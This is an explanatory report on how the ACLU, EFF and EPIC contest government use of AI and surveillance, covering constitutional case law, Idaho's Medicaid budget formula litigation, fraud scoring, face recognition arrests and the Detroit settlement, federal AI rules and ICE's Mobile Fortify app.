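# The ACLU, EFF and EPIC on government use of AI agents and surveillance

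## The three groups and the constitutional rules they rely on

Government agencies in the United States use software to determine who qualifies for public benefits, match faces in photographs and search large collections of personal data. They have also begun to adopt AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are nonprofits that have contested these uses for more than a decade. Depending on the technology, they ask for a warrant, notice, a right of appeal or a ban. Their constitutional arguments rest mainly on the Fourth Amendment, the guarantee of due process and the First Amendment. Courts have interpreted these provisions mostly in cases about human officials.

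### The organizations

The ACLU is the oldest and by far the largest of the three groups. It was founded in 1920 after the Palmer Raids, in which, by the ACLU's account, federal authorities hunting for radicals arrested thousands of people without warrants. The ACLU's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 2,175 staff nationwide, 550 attorneys and revenue of $554.6 million for the year to March 2025, not counting the state affiliates' own accounts. The ACLU takes no government money. It consists of two legal entities, one that lobbies on legislation and a foundation that litigates and educates the public. It is best known for its lawsuits, and brought more than 110 against the Trump administration in 2025. It also requests government records and files amicus briefs, in which someone outside a case offers information to the court. Technology is a modest part of its work. The annual report has six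 subject chapters, from free speech to disability rights, and none of them is about privacy or AI.

EFF was also founded in response to a raid. Early in 1990 the Secret Service, tracking a document copied from a telecom company's computer, seized the machines of Steve Jackson, a publisher in Austin, Texas. Jackson later discovered that the government had read and deleted his customers' emails. By EFF's account, no civil liberties group understood the technology well enough to help him, so three people from the computing world founded EFF that July. In his case, a court ruled for the first time that email deserves at least as much protection as telephone calls. EFF now has more than 30,000 members, and its staff includes technologists and activists as well as lawyers. EFF's *Annual Report 2024* shows income of $33.2 million and spending of $21.9 million for the 2023–24 fiscal year. Individuals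 gave $19.2 million of the income, more than half of that in legacy gifts, and companies gave less than $1 million. EFF filed 46 amicus briefs in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It also maintains a public database of police surveillance technology with more than 15,000 entries.

EPIC, a Washington research center founded in 1994, is much smaller. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 23 staff members and 2024 revenue of $3.04 million, about what the ACLU takes in every two days. EPIC accepts no money from corporations or government agencies. Nearly half of its 2024 revenue came from court awards in privacy cases, which are typically leftover settlement funds that a judge directs to a nonprofit. EPIC sues, files amicus briefs and seeks government records, but much of its work is writing documents for other institutions to act on, including comments on agencies' proposed rules,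 complaints asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate companies, and model bills. In 2024 its complaints covered Deloitte's Medicaid eligibility system in Texas and a Thomson Reuters fraud-detection product, and it published a model state privacy law with Consumer Reports.

The groups often cooperate. EFF and the ACLU signed a joint amicus brief in the most recent Supreme Court case on phone location data, as EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026) notes. They differ more in their attitudes to AI companies. EFF told Congress in June 2026 that government limits on which models a company may release are neither appropriate nor necessary, while EPIC has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI over its business practices and the security and privacy of its products. These positions are compatible, but they reflect different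 instincts about regulation.

### What software does for an agency

EFF's June 2026 testimony to a House homeland security subcommittee, submitted by a senior policy analyst, also describes an AI agent as an AI system that carries out actions, such as running searches or sending messages, as well as answering questions. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) starts from the large language model, which replies to a request with text or computer code. An agentic system connects such a model to software that can perform actions. A model on its own can read a program and list the bugs, while an agentic system configured to send email can also mail the list to an address in the request. A coding agent can write a program, run the compiler that checks it for errors, and revise the program until the check succeeds, with little human involvement.

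Most government software at issue in the older disputes did less than that. Software can analyze data, recommend a decision, or act. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a March court filing by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives an example of analysis. An agency might buy a file of the movements of thousands of phones with no names attached, and AI can supply the names. The same filing describes software that recommends a decision, a Customs and Border Protection program that studies drivers' travel patterns and flags vehicles as "suspicious" for agents to stop and search. Software acts when it takes the step itself, for instance by sending the letter that ends a benefit or by running a second search because of what the first one found.

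Legal definitions do not always keep these apart. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes a federal statute that defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions." Office practice can also blur the distinction. Guariglia warned of officials who "rubber-stamp" AI conclusions because they lack the time, procedures or interest to check them. If a caseworker approves every output unread, the software is in effect making the decisions, even if the manual requires human review.

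### Searches, hearings and speech

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and requires that a warrant rest on probable cause and describe the place to search and the persons or things to seize. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* notes that the amendment was meant to end general warrants, the open-ended writs that British officers used against the colonists. The Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral legal analysis for Congress, gives two tests for a search. Officials conduct a search when they obtain information by physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society recognizes as reasonable. A search ordinarily requires a warrant. If a court finds neither a search nor a seizure, the amendment does not limit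 what the officials did.

That account dates from May 5, 2026. Eight weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain even a short stretch of phone location data from a technology company. The account is therefore out of date on that point, but it is still a fair guide to the older law.

Procedural due process comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which bar the federal government and the states from taking life, liberty or property "without due process of law." In practice it requires notice and a fair chance to be heard, and "property" includes many public benefits that a person already receives. A state could hold every record lawfully and still violate the Constitution by cutting a disabled man's home care without telling him why. Courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the person's interest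 and the risk of error against the burden on the government.

The First Amendment protects speech, and the Supreme Court has long read it to protect association too. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the justices refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership lists because exposure would invite reprisals and drive members away. Civil liberties lawyers apply the same reasoning to surveillance, arguing that people may stay away from a meeting if they believe their attendance will be recorded, even if the government doesn't ban it. Guariglia gave a hypothetical in which a language model infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their engagement with its social media posts and their phone's location during services. The ACLU and CDT pointed to a use already under way, the State Department's AI review of online posts for "alleged terrorist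 sympathies."

Lawsuits over deterrence are hard to win, though. People who keep quiet leave little evidence of it, and if a program is secret, they have no proof that anyone was watching. The ACLU faced this problem in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), where it represented lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who feared that the government would intercept their international calls. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue, even though they had spent money to avoid interception, because they had not shown that it was "certainly impending." In surveillance cases, the First Amendment therefore serves more often as a reason to take a privacy claim seriously than as a claim that wins by itself.

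### Records in other people's hands, 1976 to 2018

Companies hold much of the data that AI systems can now analyze, and the rule for such data comes from two cases about much older technology. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the financial records his bank kept, because by revealing his affairs to the bank he took the risk that it would reveal them to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials. The Court held that using one was not a search because callers give those numbers to the phone company to place a call. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that people cannot meaningfully accept a risk when the only way to avoid it is to give up the telephone.

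Under the resulting rule, called the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for some records they share with a company. In 1979, the doctrine covered a fairly small part of life. The Congressional Research Service observes that a broad reading today would leave a potentially vast amount of digital information unprotected, because customers share so much with technology providers just by using their products.

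A second line of cases dealt with tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads. The Court found no search, adding that it had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality." In the next important case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents attached a GPS device to a car and logged its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but the majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching a device to someone's property, so its reasoning did not cover surveillance that involves no physical contact.

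The concurring opinions in *Jones* have mattered more to the groups. Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed what a record of someone's travels can expose, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a union meeting or a mosque. She also noted that because GPS tracking is cheap, it escapes the check that limited resources ordinarily place on police abuse. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four members of the Court, observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, not constitutional or statutory. Following one car around the clock for four weeks would have required officers whom a department would have spared only for an investigation of unusual importance.

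*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) brought the tracking cases and the company-records cases together. A phone connects continually to nearby radio antennas, and each connection leaves a time-stamped record with the carrier. The FBI had the phone numbers of several robbery suspects, and prosecutors obtained court orders for the location records under the Stored Communications Act. The Act required only "reasonable grounds" to think the records relevant, a lower standard than probable cause. According to Justia's summary of the case, the government cataloged Timothy Carpenter's movements over 127 days and placed his phone near four of the robberies. Carpenter, whom ACLU lawyers represented in the Supreme Court, argued that the government needed a warrant to get the records.

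Carpenter won 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion held that accessing seven days of cell-phone location records, the period covered by the shorter of the two orders in the case, is a search. The majority declined to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning that people do not truly "share" their location with a carrier, because a phone logs it just by operating and modern life is hardly possible without one.

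The majority also emphasized the power the records gave the police, and the ACLU and CDT build on this part of the opinion. Officers could compile the information "effortlessly," and it was detailed enough to reveal a person's associations as well as his movements. They could also retrace where a suspect had been months before anyone suspected him. And the carriers kept records on everyone.

The decision had limits that government lawyers have relied on since. Roberts called it narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and declined to rule on ordinary security cameras or on collection for national security. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, saw no good reason to treat cell-site records differently from the bank and telephone records in the earlier cases, since the companies had made and owned the records in all three. His objection has some force. The majority gave no formula for deciding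 which other records are revealing enough to qualify for protection, so lower courts have had to decide one technology at a time.

### When analysis costs almost nothing

Lawyers and judges developed these rules when investigators had to choose whom to watch. A detective who spent a month on one suspect could not spend it on another, and that limit did much to protect everyone else. Guariglia told Congress that many protections had relied on the high cost of surveillance, and that before smartphones nobody could go back and collect a person's past movements. The ACLU and CDT wrote that AI can process in moments datasets that would once have occupied dozens of analysts for weeks or months. These are advocates' estimates, and neither filing includes a measurement, but there is little doubt that surveillance now takes less labor.

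Its legal consequences are less clear. Courts have mostly asked how the government gets information. They have said much less about what officials may do with information they already hold, or that anyone could see, once a machine can read all of it together. *Carpenter* gives the groups an argument here, because the majority counted ease of compilation among its reasons. But the ruling was about access to records, not later analysis of them, and the other side can still cite the remark in *Knotts* about police efficiency. In its May 2026 review, the Congressional Research Service found the case law on AI and surveillance still in its infancy. It quoted a federal district judge who thought that linking cameras into larger networks, or enhancing the images with AI, could violate *Carpenter* at some point, but who did not say when.

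Due process presents a similar problem. A hearing is useful only if someone can explain the challenged decision, and an official who approved a score she did not calculate and cannot reconstruct can explain little. With an AI agent, there may be no official who reviews the analysis before the agent acts on it, in which case the first person to examine the decision is the one it harmed. State benefits agencies had this problem with much simpler software years before language models.

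## Notice, reasons and appeal when software decides benefits

Idaho used software that was little more than a spreadsheet to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for institutional care under Medicaid but choose to live at home or in the community. In 2011 a change to the formula cut many of those budgets. The ACLU's Idaho affiliate and private co-counsel sued in January 2012. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, has produced an unusually detailed account of what due process requires when a state uses a formula to set benefits.

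### How the formula set a budget

An assessor working for a state contractor visits each participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and fills in a six-page inventory of needs by hand. The assessor then types the answers into a form. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explained in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts a dollar amount for each answer. One plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75 for 2011–12. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a running total of $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. The final figure capped what she could spend on services that year.

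In July 2011 the state changed the weights, stopped counting a need for help with mobility, and lowered the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. It also began to count living situation, which offset part of that reduction, but no participant could work out the net effect without knowing the weights. Courthouse News reported that the plaintiffs said some of them had lost as much as 42 percent. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets."

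The notices sent that fall gave each person a dollar total and attributed it to the needs inventory and a review of the case file, but gave no reason for the drop. The district court blocked the cuts, and in June 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho, upheld the expanded injunction.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget takes nothing away, since current services continue for a while and the participant can appeal. Judges Smith and Clifton rejected this argument. They reasoned that the budget capped the services, so a lower one had already taken away the participant's right to the same level of care in the coming year. The chance to appeal also could not excuse a bad notice, because people need the notice to prepare the appeal. Due process requires reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare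 a responsive defense." At that stage, the judges had to decide only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win.

They did win, in March 2016, and by then the plaintiffs' lawyers had been able to examine the formula itself. The state had built it from 3,512 participant records. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 carried Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. (Judge B. Lynn Winmill put the unused share at 66 percent, a figure that fits only if the count starts after the first cull.)

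The state answered that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. Winmill thought this missed the point, because so many known errors suggested there were others, and the state's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented. Officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little. They knew it needed to be recalibrated every year but had not recalibrated it. A program manager testified that this was partly because lawyers had advised against changes during the lawsuit.

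According to the opinion, before the state abolished human reconsideration of budgets, 62 percent of the budgets reconsidered went up. People with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for reconsideration, so this figure isn't the formula's error rate, but it does suggest that human review was worth having.

### The balancing test, and why secrecy matters

Winmill decided how much procedure the state owed by applying the due process balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, a court considers the person's interest, the risk of error, the probable value of additional safeguards and the burden on the government. Recipients can lose under the test, as George Eldridge did when the Supreme Court held that the government could stop his Social Security disability payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing.

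In Idaho, nobody disputed that the private interest was substantial. The risk of error was high, and the appeal process did little to reduce it. A program manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety," a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. If she refused, the participant learned of the refusal but not the reason. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could appeal without help and that most could not read the notice.

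Winmill accepted that writing standards would cost the government money, but he expected clearer rules to offset some of that cost by shortening hearings. He therefore ordered the department to define "health and safety" and the evidence needed to prove it. The department also had to secure a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut, and to improve the formula and test it regularly.

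The state's secrecy over the assessment booklet shows how a formal right to appeal can be useless. The booklet recorded the assessor's ratings of what a person could do, such as copy a circle or ask for food. The assessor copied point scores by hand from 13 pages onto a worksheet and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and its hearing officers refused to order the booklet produced at hearings. So a participant who spotted an addition error had no way to prove it. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and lead to coaching for the test. Winmill thought that issuing a protective order and disclosing the relevant pages could meet most of those concerns, and he ordered the state to let participants use the material on appeal.

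Winmill said he was not requiring perfection. He rejected the claim that budget caps discriminate on their face, and would not hold that every cut puts a person at serious risk of institutionalization. Under his ruling, Idaho could still use a formula and reduce budgets. That is a much more modest result than the bans the groups seek on face recognition, and it keeps the main advantage of a formula, which is that two people with the same answers get the same amount.

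### A second secret

The parties settled in 2016. Idaho agreed to build a new budget system with an outside expert and chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states and the District of Columbia use, according to the ACLU of Idaho. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the assessment. Those lawyers asked for the user's manual only later, and the publisher, a professional association, refused to let participants see it.

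The state argued that its new notice would tell people enough because it would give each person every item discussed, the rating on it and the scoring key. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (2023) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale found that the notice left out the considerations assessors use to rate the help someone needs in areas such as "interacting with community members." Those are listed only in the manual, and a participant who cannot read them cannot show that the assessor ignored one. Dale called the assessment a "black box" and refused to let the state withhold the manual. The ACLU of Idaho described this as a ruling that the secrecy policy was unconstitutional, but the order is a little more cautious. Dale concluded that the manual, in whole or in part, "may be required" once someone has a right to appeal, and she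 left open substitutes such as independent assessors who have access to it.

The publisher ended its contract, and Idaho had to start again. In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, though he called its claim of substantial compliance a close call. In his *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, he ordered the state to pay a year of the plaintiffs' monitoring costs and refused their request to rewrite the interim rules. He wrote that 13 years on the case had taught him that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements."

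Idaho was still choosing a tool in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), and the affiliate's case page still listed no new system in November. In the meantime, each participant's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. That freeze is temporary and took an injunction to get, but it has probably mattered more to class members than any of the rulings on transparency.

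### Fraud scores and screening

The plaintiffs in *K.W.* could sue because they were notified of their cuts by mail. Many people never learn that software has scored them, and EPIC has worked mostly on that problem. For *Screened and Scored in the District of Columbia* (2022), its staff spent 14 months filing records requests and examining what the city's agencies had bought. They identified 29 automated systems across 20 agencies, including tools to screen housing applicants and detect food-assistance fraud. Agencies withheld details of many systems, so EPIC treated the count as a minimum. Such an inventory can show that a system exists but not how often it is wrong, which took years of litigation to find out in Idaho.

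Agencies have a serious argument for fraud scoring, because in 2020 unemployment offices received more claims than any staff could have read, many of them from organized thieves. California used a Thomson Reuters product to flag suspicious claims and stopped payment on 1.1 million of them. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that more than half, about 600,000, were legitimate. In January 2024, EPIC filed a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the product as an unfair and deceptive practice. The same month, EPIC joined the National Health Law Program and the technology nonprofit Upturn in a complaint alleging that Deloitte's eligibility system in Texas had wrongly caused people to lose Medicaid coverage.

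Pursuing the vendor makes sense when many states use the same product. But the commission does not have to act on an outside complaint, and a complaint does not restore anyone's payments. The California figures also show why it matters whether payments stop before or after a review. A fraud flag that sends a claim to an investigator does little harm to an honest claimant. If the flag stops payments first, the claimant goes without the money until someone reviews the file.

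### Federal rules since 2024

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memo setting rules for federal agencies' use of AI in systems that affect people's rights, including access to benefits. It required agencies to test these systems, assess them for discrimination, and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Agencies also had to offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

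The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025. The new one applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It keeps testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight, as well as timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate." It drops the opt-out, the discrimination assessment and the separate duty to notify people harmed by a decision. Dropping notice weakens the remaining protections, since few people appeal a decision they don't know a machine influenced. The Constitution still requires an agency to give reasons when it cuts an existing benefit. Neither memo covers national security systems, for which the White House issued a separate memorandum in June 2026.

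In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that government guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges the office examined in agencies' use of AI.

Medicare is testing AI-assisted review in a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. The pilot requires approval before Medicare pays for certain treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and they earn a share of the spending they prevent. The government says a licensed clinician must confirm every denial. That is a real safeguard, but it depends on how much time the clinician has and what the file shows, and the payment terms give the company a reason to limit both. The administration's Medicare AI plans have since raised concerns about patient data, the subject of an October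 2026 Bloomberg Law story listed in EPIC's *Government AI Use* index.

In a notice under the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to collect new kinds of personal data and to have AI draft case summaries and suggest email replies. Such help would clearly appeal to an agency with a backlog. In May 2026 EPIC and CDT urged the department to drop the changes. They objected that the notice gave no significant detail on accuracy, security or accountability, and suggested that the department had begun the changes before publishing it. They argued that these failings violate the Privacy Act.

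A tool that summarizes case files may not count as high-impact, because a person still makes the decision. But if the summary omits a tenant's medical letter and the caseworker reads only the summary, the omission can decide the case. Idaho could have published the weights in its formula, and people could then have traced each dollar to an answer on their assessment. A language model's summary comes with no list of weights that would explain it. For an appeal to work, the agency would have to keep the draft summary, the documents it was based on and a record of what the caseworker changed.

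### Colorado's law and the federal contract clause

Colorado has written some of these protections into law. Its 2026 statute on automated decisions takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*, the statute lets people correct personal data behind an adverse decision and gives them an opportunity for "meaningful human review." The Colorado Attorney General's Office must adopt rules before it takes effect.

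What counts as meaningful will depend heavily on those rules. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), filed in July with two consumer groups, EPIC welcomed the state's decision to use its rulemaking power. In its summary of the comments (EPIC, 2026), EPIC urged the state to close loopholes in the statute. The state published a draft in August. In October, EPIC asked for stronger rules, and one of its lawyers testified at the hearing. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was more concerned with consistency and wanted the definitions and consumer rights to align with Colorado's existing privacy law.

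EFF had raised a related problem with the state's earlier AI act, which gave companies that complied a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care against discrimination. EFF wanted the presumption removed because it could make discrimination harder to prove. The objection applies to any law of this type, because a company can complete every required document and still make a bad decision about a person.

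Governments can also set terms when they buy software. Idaho lost its second assessment tool because the state chose it without first settling whether participants could read the manual. In October 2026, EPIC recommended audits and protective contract language in testimony on school technology to the District of Columbia's council.

In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, drafted a standard AI clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In April EFF, EPIC, CDT and others supported its privacy and confidentiality terms but objected to a requirement that systems produce responses regardless of risk. They warned that the clause would push vendors to remove safeguards and drive responsible companies away from government work.

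GSA rewrote much of it, and by August, as EPIC acknowledged, had dropped the demand that systems produce outputs for "all lawful purposes" and added protections for government data. The remaining dispute concerned "unbiased AI principles," which derive from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and a budget office memo that December. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) had already passed guidance on the principles to the department's contracting officers in May. EPIC, EFF, CDT and Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles entirely, calling them ill-defined.

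Technology companies objected too, according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*. A GSA spokesperson told the outlet that the agency was setting requirements to protect government data and welcomed more comment. In early October the clause was still drawing both "praise and concern," according to a FedScoop headline that EPIC indexed. A benefits office illustrates the groups' objection. A vendor can test whether a system gives two applicants with the same facts the same answer, but testing for neutrality is much harder when the contract does not define it. A neutrality test also would not explain to a person why their benefits had been cut.

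## Face recognition and police AI, from local bans to ICE's phone app

In the benefits cases, the groups accepted that a state may use a formula if people can see how it works and contest the result. They object more strongly to face recognition, software that compares an image of a face with stored images to suggest or confirm an identity. EFF and EPIC want governments to stop using it. The ACLU also opposes police use, but it has negotiated rules for a police department that planned to keep using the software.

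### Why the groups asked for bans

In 2019 EFF started a campaign called About Face to win local bans on government use of face recognition. Once 100 people in a city had signed its petition, EFF would work with local partners to take it to lawmakers, according to Biometric Update's *EFF launches campaign for local bans on government use of facial recognition*. EFF also wrote a model bill that would bar a local government from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using a face recognition system, or using information from anyone else's, so police could not get around the ban by asking a neighboring department to run the search. People scanned in violation of the law could sue for at least $1,000 each, plus lawyers' fees. The bill would also exclude the resulting evidence from proceedings under that government's jurisdiction, though a city has jurisdiction over few proceedings.

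In March 2020 the ACLU sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for records on face scans at airports. EPIC (2026) describes its work as "a long campaign to ban facial recognition."

EFF's campaign argued that face recognition software makes mistakes, and makes more of them with women, young people and ethnic minorities. But EFF wanted a ban "even if these disparate error rates were addressed," because people who expect cameras to identify them everywhere may avoid legal activities. Testing, using better photographs and requiring other evidence can all reduce the harm from errors, but they do not address a demonstrator's fear that police will identify everyone in the crowd. A more accurate system would make that fear more reasonable.

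Advocates also have a legal reason to go to legislatures rather than judges. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world." Lawyers can argue, citing *Carpenter*, that a system that can name every passer-by is very different from an officer who recognizes one face, but until courts accept that argument, a statute is the safer protection.

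### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned a possible match, an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police put his photo in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* page states that the contractor had not been in the store that day and knew of the theft only from the same poor video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak this evidence was. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

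ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a later Florida case explains why the lineup made matters worse. The software converts each face into a numerical template and returns the stored faces whose templates are closest. It will usually find a lookalike in a big enough database, even if the culprit isn't there. Police then fill out the lineup with people who resemble the lookalike, and who tend to look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who picks him repeats the software's mistake, but the officer thinks he now has two pieces of evidence. The similarity score can also mislead, because a score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that the two photos show the same person.

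The ACLU, its Michigan affiliate and a University of Michigan law clinic sued Detroit in April 2021. The city settled in June 2024 and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. It also paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out the terms. Police may not hold a lineup based only on a face recognition lead, and a lead plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. A detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Lineups may not reuse the photo the software returned. Officers may not tell the witness about the match, and must show the photos one at a time.

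Analysts must also record how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up. The count matters because a match to a man's old license photo is a poor reason to suspect him if the system missed three newer ones. If prosecutors bring charges, they get these forms, and defense lawyers may then obtain them. The department also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017.

The ACLU calls these the best practices in the country for departments that insist on using the technology, but still considers police use "in any form" to be "deeply problematic." One of its lawyers said after the settlement that Detroit officers could get a lead from face recognition and then "do old-fashioned police work," whereas EFF's model bill would not let police use the technology even for leads.

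Weaker rules have a poor record. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had a written policy that face recognition matches were "strictly investigative leads" when they arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. His complaint alleges that the officer's warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant and that a search of license plate records had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county. The policy did not specify what other evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant.

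A federal judge in Kentucky has given the demand for corroboration some constitutional support. On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested over a fraudulent check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also found that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, does not at this stage have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The ruling is less strict than Detroit's rules, because a lineup identification might still count as corroboration.

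Defendants can raise any of this only if they know police used the software. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Miles* that the state must disclose any use of face recognition in its investigation and explain how it was used, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* index.

### How many wrongful arrests

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false face recognition match. Yu and Wessler had counted 14 in April in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*. The fifteenth was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office extradited to Florida and held for nearly three months. The ACLU and CDT counted at least 12 in a March 2026 brief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*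 gives at least nine as of the same month.

Delays in cases becoming public explain much of this. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail on Maryland warrants after her arrest in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Without the two cases that emerged in March and April, the April list has 12. Delay does not fully explain the federation's count of nine, because its paper describes one of the cases that emerged in March. The federation probably used an older tally or a stricter standard for documented cases.

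Some cases are also hard to classify. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Lynch over a $50 drug sale in 2015. He maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but he never got enough records to test that claim. Neither Lynch nor Osorio is on the April list. Adding Osorio would bring the total to 16.

None of these figures is an error rate. The federation reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in the first five years they used it, but no comparable count exists of how many of those people were innocent. The ACLU's list omits anyone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail or never learned how police had found them. The cases do show the same mistake recurring, since in more than half of the 15 cases a witness picked the lookalike from a photo lineup.

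### Standards instead of a ban

The Federation of American Scientists favors regulating face recognition over banning it. It notes that in controlled settings, such as passport checks, modern systems err about once in 1,000 attempts, depending on conditions. Police and child-protection organizations have used face recognition to identify suspects, missing children and victims of sex trafficking. For police, the main argument against a complete ban is that it would prevent these identifications along with the false arrests.

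The federation concedes that accuracy is much lower with surveillance images, and that better training data will reduce but not eliminate the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. It wants research on realistic images, audits, tools that warn when a result is unreliable, and strict protocols for use. It doesn't think a human check is enough, because the software often outperforms people and tends to fail on difficult images that people also get wrong. The ACLU's Florida complaint adds that professional face examiners have averaged error rates of about 30 percent on simulated tasks.

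Detroit's settlement is close to what the federation recommends, and it would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests. But the paper does not cover mass surveillance, so it does not address EFF's argument that even accurate face recognition is dangerous. The ACLU counts at least twenty jurisdictions that have banned police use of face recognition, including San Francisco, Boston, Minneapolis and Vermont, but those bans do not apply to federal agents.

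### Mobile Fortify

In spring 2025 DHS launched Mobile Fortify, a phone app for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). An agent uses the phone to scan someone's face or fingerprints. The app compares the scan with several federal databases, including the system CBP built to check travelers at ports of entry, and reports possible matches. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Once agents have a name, they can reportedly run a "Super Query" for the person's vehicles, addresses and travel records (Castillo, *Eyes Everywhere*).

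People cannot refuse a scan by ICE's phone app, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years, including those of U.S. citizens. These facts come from the department's own privacy analysis, which EPIC (2025) cited in a coalition letter it led that November. The letter, addressed to the DHS chief privacy officer, asked ICE to stop using the app in the field immediately. It also cited reports that ICE can treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status, even against contrary evidence. In Detroit, by contrast, police cannot use a match alone to justify a lineup.

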